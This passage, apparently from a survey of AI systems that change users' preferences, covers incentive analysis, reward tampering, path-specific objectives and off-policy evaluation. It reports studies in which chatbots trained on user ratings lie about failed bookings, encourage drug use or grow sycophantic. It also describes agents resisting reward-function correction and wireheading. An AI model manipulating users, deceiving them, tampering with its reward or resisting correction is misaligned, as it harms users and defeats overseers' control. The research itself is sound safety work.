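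In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he rates this situation at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. Charlie would originally have rated this outcome at 0, an improvement, but he now rates it at −5 because he is anxious and still short of his target. Carroll and colleagues admit that the story is a little implausible, but it shows how an agent can meet someone's original goal by a method that replaces that goal.

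Initial reward can also make an agent prevent change. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a robot and a person make soup together. Each soup needs three onion deliveries and one plate delivery, and the person comes to enjoy whichever task they do. Suppose the person initially enjoys only delivering plates. Under real-time reward, the robot has an incentive to block the person's access to the plates until they learn to enjoy delivering onions, because each soup then offers three enjoyable deliveries instead of one. Under initial reward, the robot has an incentive to keep the person away from the onions, because they might come to enjoy delivering them and deliver fewer plates.

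### Comparing and adding evaluations

A defender of real-time reward can accept Bob's table and still argue that the agent should influence him, because his evaluations over three steps add up to 100 with influence and 30 without it. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument assumes both that we can compare the scores of different selves and that we can add scores from different times.

In their most effective example against the comparison, both selves think inaction is better at every step, so there is no normative ambiguity. The initial self rates inaction 5 and influence 0, and the influenced self rates them 25 and 20. The case otherwise works like Bob's. Over three steps, inaction earns a real-time total of 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Both selves rate this plan 10 points below inaction, but maximizing real-time reward still selects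 it because the influenced self scores both actions higher than the initial self does.

Reward learning makes this problem worse. As with Alice's dinners, choices reveal only the differences between someone's scores. A method that learns from choices therefore can't determine whether the influenced self's scores are 25 and 20 or 5 and 0, yet the best policy under real-time reward depends on which pair is right. Subtracting 100 from both of influenced Bob's scores likewise leaves his choices unchanged, but constant influence then totals −100 over three steps, and inaction does better. Of the eight objectives, only real-time and final reward are sensitive to such constants, because only under those two can the agent choose which self's constant it receives.

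The defender might answer that the influenced self really is happier, and that an agent that ignored this would neglect the person's welfare. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their example could instead cast doubt on following the selves' unanimous preference. They favor the person's autonomy, since both selves have already said what they want the agent to do. A good independent measure of welfare would strengthen the defender's case, but choices alone do not provide one.

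Adding scores over time is a separate assumption. Some philosophers deny that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments, since the order of events and the story they form may matter too. Carroll and colleagues accept addition in their comparison, using sums for every objective in their table. The reduction theorem does not require sums, because U(ξ) can be any function of the history. For example, designers could score a history by its worst step and still turn the problem into an MDP.

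### One structure, two verdicts

Carroll and colleagues argue against the idea that designers could avoid arguing about each case by finding one general rule that derives the right policy from the mathematics. In their example, Diana is tired, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she rates doing nothing +10 and a nudge −100. When energised, she rates doing nothing −100 and a nudge +100, and she wants the nudges even for times when she will be tired and won't want them.

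Diana's case has the same numbers and transitions as Bob's, and only the names differ. But many people who would protect natural Bob from conspiracy theories would side with energised Diana, because her preferences seem to match what Diana cares about on reflection. A rule that uses only the numbers and transitions must treat the two cases alike, so these people will think it gets one of them wrong.

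One could resolve the conflict between the cases by denying that they differ and holding that the trainer should leave Diana alone. She may have good reason to want an evening on the couch, and a trainer that keeps interrupting it is being paternalistic. Carroll and colleagues take this view seriously and mark the trainer's nudges as hard to assess.

Another objection is that the model leaves out important facts, such as whether the agent made false claims or whether the person had asked for help in advance. This seems right, and Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description. A designer who can tell the cases apart can also write a U(ξ) that explicitly favours natural Bob and energised Diana. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a good objective for any particular case, but it shows that designers need information beyond the reward functions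 and their dynamics. A social media platform may influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics, so its designers would need this information for far more cases than anyone could label by hand.

### Training on users' reactions

AI developers have begun to train language models on their users' reactions, so these incentives matter in practice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked with users played by other language models, which rated the conversations thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

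Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The setting closest to Bob's involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, users who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned not to mention the dangers, and many more users tried it. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, but it is relevant here because the chatbot gained by moving users into a state in which they rated it more highly.

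Other settings fit the DR-MDP less well. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to say that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip. This counts as changing θ only because its operational definition includes beliefs. In therapy-style conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who already wanted encouragement, so it could raise its ratings without changing θ. The experiments show that training on ratings can produce manipulation, but only some of it works by changing what people want.

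In the therapy setting, even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to those users while behaving well with almost everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change. Mixing safety data into the training barely helped, even when it made up 75% of the data. Removing conversations that another model flagged as harmful worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot replaced its lies with subtler attempts to talk users out of booking.

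Most of these conversations had only one or two exchanges. With horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. The study therefore leaves open whether a longer horizon makes slow influence more worthwhile, as the theory predicts for cases like Bob's.

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) later trained chatbots on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they built a model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would give a reply a heart emoji, then trained chatbots to earn these "Love Reactions" while also scoring well on helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight on the emoji raised the reaction rate by 9.7% and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The replies became more positive and bubbly, but scores for helpfulness and safety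 fell. With too much weight on the emoji, the chatbot could start repeating closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

The experiment used real users but did not measure their preferences separately from their reactions. More hearts could mean that the chatbot's replies had improved, that it had become more effective at asking for affection, or that people had come to want a more affectionate chatbot. A DR-MDP would represent the last possibility as a change in θ, but the reaction rate can't distinguish it from the other two.

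OpenAI met a related problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison (2025) quotes the company's view that the changes as a whole weakened its primary reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This could help against flattery that people tire of. But if long-term satisfaction means the ratings people give later, it is just real-time or final reward over a longer horizon. Maximizing real-time reward is safe for Bob over two steps but not over three.

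A more recent method tracks several kinds of user behaviour over several time spans instead of predicting one positive reaction. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) presents this as a way to notice when a chatbot is gaming its reward and correct the problem by counting particular user behaviours for or against the chatbot. Developers get a more detailed record, but they still have to decide which behaviours count as good.

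### Setting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran's framework, Constructive Alignment, does not try to make one objective carry all these judgements. The agent estimates the person's well-being over the whole trajectory and tries to improve it, but it may only use policies that stay within certain limits. Besides the cap on influence and the requirement that the person should not much regret the result, these include:

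- *Inner coherence*: the total conflict between layers of a person's preferences, such as immediate wants and lasting values, must stay below a set level.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the agent must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less certain the agent is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this one.

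The cap on influence, which Kanwal and Tran call *bounded influence*, comes closest to the objectives above. If Δ_t is the distance between the agent's average θ and the baseline's at time t, the agent must satisfy

Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B, and Δ_t ≤ δ_max at every t.

Bob is coded as 0 or 1, as before, and the baseline is inaction. Constant influence over three actions then gives distances of 0, 1, 1 and 1, so a budget of B = 3 with δ_max = 1 allows everything, while B = 0 allows only inaction.

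An intermediate limit can reduce how many people the agent changes without reducing how much it changes each of them. Suppose B = 0.3, δ_max = 0.1 and the agent uses real-time reward as its estimate of well-being. Its best policy is to influence Bob at the first step with 10% probability, then keep influencing him if he has changed and leave him alone if he hasn't. The average distance never exceeds 0.1, and the expected reward is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 100 = 37, compared with 30 for inaction. Among a thousand people like Bob, about a hundred would become committed conspiracy theorists and the rest would see no conspiracy theories at all. Designers could prevent this by limiting the influence on each person instead of the average.

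The epistemic integrity limit would handle this case better. If the conspiracy theories are false and Bob comes to believe them, the agent has increased his factual errors, and even the 10% policy fails. Diana's trainer could pass, since encouraging someone to exercise need not give them false beliefs. The two cases no longer have the same structure once beliefs are a separate variable. But this limit doesn't cover influence that leaves beliefs accurate, such as a feed that gradually gives Bob a taste for celebrity gossip. Designers would have to rely on the other limits for that, and Kanwal and Tran leave them to choose the budget, the baseline and the measure of distance.

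## Influence diagrams that trace the agent's effect on human reward

Designers can cap an agent's influence on a person, but the agent may still gain from changing that person. They can also look for an objective that removes this gain, and check a candidate objective with a *causal influence diagram*. This is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables can directly affect which others. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to predict what a system trained on a given objective has an incentive to control.

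A square *decision node* stands for a choice the agent makes, a diamond-shaped *utility node* for a reward, and a round *chance node* for anything else, such as a person's opinions. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected sum of the utility nodes. An arrow into a chance or utility node means the variable at its tail may affect the variable at its head. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent can observe before it chooses. Arrows cannot form a loop, so to show the agent and a person affecting each other, a modeller draws new nodes for every time step.

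Leaving out an arrow is a much stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out a direct effect, while a drawn arrow only allows for an effect that may turn out to be zero.

### Bob's case as a diagram

Take two steps of Bob's case under real-time reward, where Bob as he is at each step scores that step. The diagram has two decisions (A₀ and A₁), two chance nodes (θ₀ and θ₁) and two utility nodes (R₀ and R₁), with these arrows:

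- θ₀ → R₀ and A₀ → R₀, because the first score depends on Bob's initial condition and the first action;
- A₀ → θ₁, because the first action determines Bob's next condition;
- θ₁ → R₁ and A₁ → R₁, because the second score depends on his new condition and the second action;
- θ₀ → A₀ and θ₁ → A₁, because the agent observes Bob's condition before it acts.

The diagram has no arrow from θ₀ to θ₁ because the action alone determines what Bob becomes. The important path is A₀ → θ₁ → R₁, where the agent changes Bob and the changed Bob gives the reward.

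If the designers switch to initial reward, they replace θ₁ → R₁ with θ₀ → R₁. The arrow A₀ → θ₁ must stay because it represents a fact about Bob that no choice of objective can change.

### Instrumental control incentives

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if its effect on X, taken apart from all its other effects, makes a difference to its utility. Let U be the total utility. Let U_{X_d} be the total if X took the value it would have had under some decision d, while everything else followed from the decision the agent actually made. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy π*, some d gives

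E_{π*}[ U_{X_d} | o ] ≠ E_{π*}[ U | o ],

where o is what the agent observes before deciding.

The definition covers a single decision, so the agent's second action must follow a fixed rule. Suppose the rule is to do whatever Bob rates higher at the time. The best first action is then to leave him alone, for a total of 20. If θ₁ became "influenced" without the agent taking the action that natural Bob scores at −100, the total would be 10 + 100 = 110. Since 110 differs from 20, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on θ₁, even though its best policy never influences Bob. Under initial reward, with the second action fixed at "do nothing", the total is 20 whatever happens to θ₁, so there is no such incentive.

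A designer can often rule out an incentive from the diagram alone, without knowing the probabilities or rewards. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one set of probabilities and rewards consistent with the diagram produces the incentive. The incentive is therefore impossible without such a path, but it may also be absent when a path exists, depending on the actual values.

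Later decisions complicate the test. If Bob's second action depends on θ₁, the path A₀ → θ₁ → A₁ → R₁ remains after the switch to initial reward, so the diagram alone can no longer rule out the incentive.

Under an earlier definition, an agent had an incentive to control a variable X if it would benefit from being able to set X. A chess program would therefore always have an incentive to control whether its opponent resigns immediately, even though it has no way to make that happen. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives this example and adds the requirement that the agent's decision can affect X.

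### A recommender that predicts clicks

In the main safety example of Everitt and colleagues, a recommender chooses posts to maximise clicks. It observes a model of the user's original opinions. The posts shape the user's later opinions, and clicks depend on both the posts and those opinions.

The recommender might do better if the user's original opinions had been different, but no choice of posts can change them, so they carry no instrumental control incentive. The later opinions can carry one because they lie on a path from posts to clicks. If emotional users click more predictably, the recommender can gain by choosing posts that stir strong emotions.

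The proposed redesign rewards the recommender for *predicted* clicks, which come from a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Posts still affect the user's later opinions, but no arrow leads from those opinions to the reward. The recommender still has an incentive to choose posts that suit the user, because they raise predicted clicks.

This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. A model fitted to logs of long sessions might learn that people click on angry posts after reading twenty other angry posts. The recommender would then get reward for the whole sequence, including the change in the user's mood. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

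### Tampering with the reward function

An agent that learns from people can interfere with the software that turns their feedback into reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish the *intended* reward function from the *implemented* one, which the agent maximises. The implemented function is typically a computer program that people may update over time.

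An agent can raise its reward by rewriting the program that computes it or the program's output, which researchers often call wireheading. For example, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. An agent can also influence the feedback that people use to train or update the program. The paper classifies both as reward-function tampering, because both can make the program reward something other than the intended task.

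The two affect the person very differently, however. Rewriting a file doesn't change the person's wishes, so the person can notice the fault and object, but influencing the feedback may change those wishes, and then the person sees nothing to correct. In a DR-MDP, only influencing the feedback would show up as a change in θ, because θ describes the person and not the program.

The paper's test case is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the program at first pays for rocks instead. Visiting the user's square corrects this, while two other squares let the agent flip the payments itself. A standard agent makes both payments positive and collects everything. Each of the following designs cuts a different arrow to prevent this kind of behaviour:

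| Design | What scores the agent's plans | Arrow it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Current-reward optimisation | The reward function implemented now | From later reward functions to the rewards |
| The same, ignoring later changes | The reward function implemented now | Also from later reward functions to the later actions in the plan |
| Direct learning | The intended reward function, inferred from feedback | From the implemented reward function to the rewards |
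| Counterfactual reward | The function that would have resulted under a fixed, safe policy | From the agent's actual actions to the function that scores them |
| Belief-based reward | The implemented function, applied to the agent's estimate of the state | From observations directly to the rewards |

Current-reward optimisation on its own leaves an incentive to resist correction. If the agent foresees that a new reward function will lead it to act differently later, it does better under the current function by keeping it. In the grid, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. The variant that ignores later changes to the reward function makes its plans as if the current one would govern all its future actions. It therefore has no reason to avoid the user or alter the payments, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

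In direct learning, the agent treats feedback only as evidence about the intended reward, so it visits the user as soon as possible. It can still have an incentive to get more evidence by unwelcome means, such as forceful interrogation. The designers must also specify how feedback relates to the intended reward, because the agent never observes that reward and can't learn the relationship from data. If they assume the feedback is Boltzmann-rational, the agent will misread feedback it has corrupted.

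Counterfactual reward avoids that problem when the agent can learn how people update the program. In the grid, an agent following the safe policy would walk to the user and stay there, so the actual agent predicts that the program would have come to reward diamonds and acts on that prediction. But it may ignore a genuine correction that people would not have made under the safe policy.

Belief-based reward deals with false inputs, such as a GPS bug that makes a self-driving car appear to have arrived. Observations then affect the reward only through the agent's estimate of the car's location, which the agent must keep accurate for planning. The reward function must also interpret that estimate correctly. A reward function that sees the whole history of actions and observations could in principle prevent the agent from exploiting false inputs without removing any arrow from the diagram, by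 rewarding only one approved sequence of behaviour. The paper acknowledges that a designer who could write such a function might as well program the behaviour directly.

Two of the paper's assumptions limit how far its results apply to people. The first is that the intended task is fixed, so the diagrams have no arrow from the agent's actions to what the user really wants. The second is that the implemented reward function has no direct effect on the world. That is reasonable for a file on a server but not for a person's preferences, which affect what the person does. If Charlie's assistant makes him anxious about dehydration, he drinks more because his target has changed. Even if the reward is calculated only from his original target, a path runs from the assistant's action through θ to the amount he drinks, and from there to the reward.

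### Riggable and influenceable learning

Cutting arrows is one way to protect a learning process. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) ask what properties the process should have. They describe it as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions given the agent's complete history h of actions and observations.

The process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on which environment μ the agent is in, and the history matters only as evidence about μ:

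P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

A process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function is the same under every policy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process may be influenceable.

Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and settles the matter by asking one parent. Being a banker earns 10 by the banker's reward function, and being a doctor earns 1 by the doctor's. What kind of learning this is depends on what the parents would say:

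- If the parents agree, with even odds on either career, asking one of them simply reveals the answer. The process is uninfluenceable.
- If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, asking either one gives even odds, so the child cannot push the average towards banking. The process is unriggable. But in the case where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the choice of parent decides the career, so the child still influences the result.
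- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child picks a career by picking a parent. The process is riggable.

A riggable process can make an agent act against every reward function it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 point under both functions. The agent asks her anyway, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father.

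It can also make an agent avoid learning. In a grid version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, but an agent that asks neither stays evenly split between the banker and doctor reward functions. Under that even split, going straight for the banker's money is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, where 0.1 is the penalty for a move. Under the doctor function, which either parent would have taught it, the same trip is worth −0.1, while going straight for the stethoscope is worth 0.9.

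Unriggability alone does not prevent manipulation either. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the reward functions for white and black, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

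Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable process, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. In the example of the coin-flipping parents, the equivalent uninfluenceable process assigns the reward function 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor when both parents say "banker", although neither parent recommended that function. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that the agent is learning what anyone meant to teach it.

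Armstrong and colleagues' general remedy is to define the reward counterfactually. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope *would have* contained had nobody switched the agent on, writing its own has no effect. For Bob, this means inferring what he would have wanted without the recommender. The drawback is that the agent must disregard anything he comes to value because of it, including a taste he is glad to have acquired. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want the stronger guarantee have to settle a great deal in advance.

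### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a method that also covers cases like Charlie's, where preferences affect the world. They divide the state into a robust part S and a *delicate* part Z. A delicate variable is one for which it is hard to specify a reward and easy for deliberate action to do harm, as with a person's political beliefs. A *path-specific objective* credits an action only with effects that reach the reward without passing through Z. The calculation has three steps:

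1. The designers choose a default action and predict how Z would develop after it.
2. They simulate the action under consideration, letting S respond but holding Z to the prediction.
3. They add up the rewards in this simulation, with a fixed policy standing in for the agent's later actions.

In Charlie's case, θ stays at his original target throughout the simulation, so he drinks no more than before and the assistant gains nothing by making him anxious. The initial-reward objective doesn't remove the incentive to make him anxious, because it fixes only the θ used to score the outcome, and the θ that determines his behaviour can still change.

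Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to get an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. A standard agent does so. If the person's position is treated as delicate and the simulation holds it at "on the path", the short path is worth nothing and the agent takes the long one. But if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this responsiveness desirable in many cases.

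They present several earlier designs as special cases that differ in how they predict Z. The click-predicting recommender and current-reward optimisation hold Z at its present value, while counterfactual reward is based on how Z would develop under another policy.

The same responsiveness has a worse result for Bob. His case has no robust state, so the agent's actions affect later rewards only through θ, and the path-specific objective ignores all of those effects. The agent therefore considers only his score for the current step, as the myopic agent does. If a friend turns him into a conspiracy theorist for a single step, the agent keeps him one from then on, even though it never uses his opinions as a means to later reward.

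For this reason Farquhar and colleagues add a condition that the delicate state must be *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs might be stable, since most people think for themselves and others push them in many directions. But the posts that most interest someone may also be the ones that would radicalise them, in which case a recommender designed only to show interesting posts will radicalise them. An example can show that a system is unstable, but proving stability remains an open problem.

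Farquhar and colleagues' own experiment used an unstable system, a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built in 2020. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw and visited more often after good recommendations. Every ten steps, copies of the best-performing recommenders replaced the worst. This selection favoured recommenders that made users more predictable, so Farquhar and colleagues applied the path-specific objective to the scores used for selection. They treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, since they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service.

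Preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Loyalty changed about as much as before. The extra computation added less than 15% to training time. Preferences still drifted, though. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics.

Step 2 is also hard to carry out outside a simulation. It combines the world's response to one action with the preferences that would have followed another, and both can't be observed in a single run of a real system. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot in general identify these effects beyond one time step without further assumptions. An operator would need a trustworthy model of how users change, and errors in that model would cause errors in the objective.

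### Influence as a means and influence as a side effect

The path criterion finds influence that an agent can use to gain reward. Carroll and colleagues check whether optimal policies change θ, so they also count influence that is only a side effect.

The two definitions give different results for Derek, the reluctant poet. Under initial reward, his assistant's action leads to θ, but no path continues from θ to the reward, so there is no instrumental control incentive on θ. Carroll and colleagues' definition does imply an incentive for influence, because making him a poet changes what he wants. Charlie's case has an incentive under both definitions, because his anxiety makes him drink more.

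The definitions can also differ in the other direction. In the two-step version of Bob's case under real-time reward, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on θ₁ because Bob's condition affects its total reward. But its only optimal policy is to leave him alone, so it has no incentive under Carroll and colleagues' definition. A designer who looked only at optimal behaviour over two steps would miss a path of influence that would increase the agent's total reward over three.

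Removing the path helps even if side effects remain, because an agent that gains from changing people has a reason to get better at it as its abilities grow, while one that changes them by accident does not. Carroll and colleagues cite the simulated recommender as evidence that side effects matter too. The simulation supports their point, but its users were designed to become more interested in everything they saw, so it can't show how common such instability is among real users.

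Neither definition measures how strong an incentive is. A path in a diagram looks the same whether the agent would gain a thousandth of a click or a thousand clicks, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't be used to compare the two.

A diagram can also leave out part of the process that shapes the system. Suppose a company rewards its recommender for predicted clicks, refits the click model every month to users' latest opinions, and keeps whichever version of the recommender earns the most over a year. A path then runs from posts to users' opinions to the next click model to the year's earnings. A diagram of a single month omits this path, even though the company's choice between versions favors those that changed users' opinions in profitable ways.

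## Rewards that change with time and rewards that change with the agent's actions

A company that refits its click model every month assumes that its users change, but it does not need to know why, because new data reflect a change whatever its cause. Much of the research on changing decision problems similarly lets rewards or transition probabilities vary with time and treats the variation as something the agent does not cause.

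In a *non-stationary MDP*, the transition function T_t(s′ | s, a) and the reward function R_t(s, a) can change from one time step t to the next. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines an MDP as stationary if the joint distribution of the next state and the reward, given the current state and action, stays the same over time. Alice's reward for a burger would be non-stationary if, for example, it declined with age as 6 − 0.1t, where t counts months. If a salad were always worth 4 to her, she would enjoy the two equally after 20 months.

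The time index allows any change. Month 30 happens only once, and the definition does not link R₃₀ to R₂₉, so the model predicts nothing until someone restricts the changes. In *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Yeung and Zhang (1999) proposed one restriction, the *hidden-mode MDP*. The environment has a small number of modes that the agent can't observe, and each mode selects an ordinary MDP. The modes follow a Markov chain, so the probability q(m′ | m) of the next mode m′ depends only on the current mode m. An elevator system, for instance, might switch between a morning rush, an evening rush and quiet periods. The model is a special case of a POMDP in which the mode is part of the hidden state.

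*Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses a similar model and gives the example of a self-driving car facing congestion, bad weather and road closures. Some agents learn the modes as they go. One method, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (2020), keeps a separate model for each mode, uses the one that currently has the smallest error, and starts a new one when the errors exceed a threshold.

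If the mode is θ, Alice might have burger phases and salad phases, with a 5% chance of switching each month. The agent would have to infer the current phase from her orders, which a later section covers. The switching probability q(m′ | m) does not depend on the agent's action, so nothing the agent orders can start or end a phase.

### Passive, active and hybrid change

*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer et al., 2020) classifies non-stationary problems by the scope of the change and by what drives it. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar et al., 2023) draws on that review to distinguish passive, active and hybrid change, where hybrid change combines the other two.

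One example of active change is a robot that does one task a day. Walking earns 8 and running earns 10, but each run wears out the motors and reduces all later rewards by a small fraction. Suppose the fraction is 1%. A robot that runs every day earns less than 8 a day after 23 runs, and by day 48 its total has fallen behind that of a robot that always walks. A method built for passive change treats the falling rewards as the result of outside causes. Running still earns more than walking on any given day, so the method keeps choosing to run, which wears out the motors further.

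The same mistake can occur with people. Suppose a news app's ratings fall by one point a month under its deployed policy and now stand at 60. A passive model predicts that ratings will fall to 48 in a year whatever the app shows. An active model might attribute the fall to clickbait reducing readers' trust. It would then predict that ratings will stay at 60 if the app switches to serious news.

If the app has shown clickbait every month, both models fit its logs perfectly, and telling them apart requires variation in what the app showed. Suppose instead that the app chose clickbait or news at random each month with equal probability. Ratings for both kinds of content drop by two points after a month of clickbait and stay level after a month of news. The average fall is still one point a month, but the logs now contain evidence about its cause.

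### Forecasting a policy from another policy's data

Estimating how well one policy would do from data that another policy gathered is called *off-policy evaluation*. Chandak and colleagues' method, OPEN, does this for passive, active and hybrid change. It divides the data into episodes, such as the app's months, and allows each episode's decision problem to depend on the previous problem and on what the agent did in it. Let β be the policy that gathered the data, π the policy under evaluation, and J_i(π) the expected total reward of π in episode i. The method works as follows:

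1. It estimates what π would have earned in each past episode. To do so it multiplies the observed rewards by *importance ratios*, which compare how likely π and β were to take the recorded actions. An episode full of actions that π favours gets a large weight.
2. It estimates how J(π) changes from one episode to the next when π itself is running. For this it multiplies the estimate for episode i + 1 by the importance ratio ρ_i for the whole of episode i.
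3. It fits a rule that predicts the next performance from past performances.
4. It applies the rule repeatedly, feeding each prediction into the next, to forecast the episodes ahead.

Step 2 is necessary because β's actions affect the data in two ways. They determine what reward the agent receives next month, and they also determine what next month's readers are like. In the app's case, let π always show news. Each month of news then has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2 and each month of clickbait a ratio of 0. If news would earn 60 this month, the four equally likely pairs of months contribute as follows:

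| This month | Next month | News rating next month | Weight, correcting next month only | Weight, correcting both months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | Clickbait | not observed | 0 | 0 |
| Clickbait | News | 58 | 2 | 0 |
| News | Clickbait | not observed | 0 | 0 |
| News | News | 60 | 2 | 4 |
| **Estimate** | | | **59** | **60** |

Correcting only next month's actions gives 59, the passive model's answer, because half of the news ratings come from readers who have just had a month of clickbait. Correcting both months gives 60, which is what the app would get if it showed only news. If the designers know that all change is passive, they can skip the correction for this month, because readers change the same way whatever the app shows them.

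The distinction also makes no difference to the forecast when π and β are the same policy, because every ratio is then 1 and neither correction changes the estimate. If the app plans to keep choosing at random, the logged fall of one point a month is the right forecast whether clickbait or the season caused it. An operator who never considers changing the policy can therefore have accurate forecasts without learning from them that the policy is causing the damage.

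Step 3 is statistically difficult because the estimates of past performance are very noisy, and noise in a regression's input pulls the estimated slope towards zero. In the simplest linear case, if the noise and the true performances have equal sums of squares, the estimated slope is half its true value. OPEN therefore predicts each estimate from the previous one and uses the smoothed prediction as the input. This works because the previous estimate is uncorrelated with the new estimate's noise. The technique is called instrumental-variable regression and comes from economics and causal inference. OPEN also weights the squared errors instead of the rewards, to limit the effect of very large ratios. Chandak and colleagues prove that the fitted rule converges to the true one when the relationships are linear and depend on one past episode.

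The method relies on two substantive assumptions. The first is that β sometimes took each action that π would take, so an app that has only shown clickbait can't use OPEN to evaluate news. The second is that the way performance changes is fixed, and that π's past performance is enough to predict its next performance under any given policy. Chandak and colleagues describe a motor that violates the second assumption because it wears down without any visible effect until it breaks. A reader who gradually loses trust but keeps giving the same ratings until they delete the app would violate it too.

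### How the method performed

Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN in four simulations. Each run had 2,000 logged episodes, from which the method had to predict average performance over the next 200. They ran 30 trials for every method at each rate of change. The simulations were:

- the walking and running robot;
- a car whose engine weakens in proportion to its average speed in the previous episode;
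- a diabetes patient whose body alternates between two settings, which is passive change;
- four air ambulances serving 34 zones, where the rate of urgent calls rises and falls and the ambulances slow down with use, which is hybrid change.

The experiments compared OPEN with an estimator that ignores change, a version of that estimator that uses only the latest 400 episodes, and a method for passive change from *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020). The estimator that ignores change became less accurate as the simulations changed faster. The passive method followed the trend better, but OPEN was generally more accurate. In one illustrated example, the robot mostly walked in the logged data, while the policy under evaluation made it run more often. OPEN correctly predicted that performance would fall faster once that policy took over.

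OPEN also beat the passive method on the diabetes simulation, which has no active change to correct for. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to the passive method's use of wave-shaped curves, which extrapolate poorly. The same problem may explain some of OPEN's advantage in the other simulations, so the results don't show how much the correction for active change contributed. When change was fast, OPEN's estimates sometimes varied widely between trials. OPEN also gives no confidence intervals, and Chandak and colleagues say that using it as it stands in safety-critical settings would be irresponsible.

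Using J(π) for human reward has a further problem, because it adds up rewards as they arrive, just as the real-time reward objective does. Over a long run, constant influence on Bob would therefore score higher than inaction, even if the forecast were perfectly accurate.

### Performative prediction

Many deployed systems only make predictions, but people act on those predictions. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study this kind of feedback, and include recommendations that shape preferences among their examples. Let φ stand for the parameters of the predictive model, to keep them apart from the person's θ. Deploying φ produces a distribution of data D(φ), and the *performative risk* is the expected loss on that distribution:

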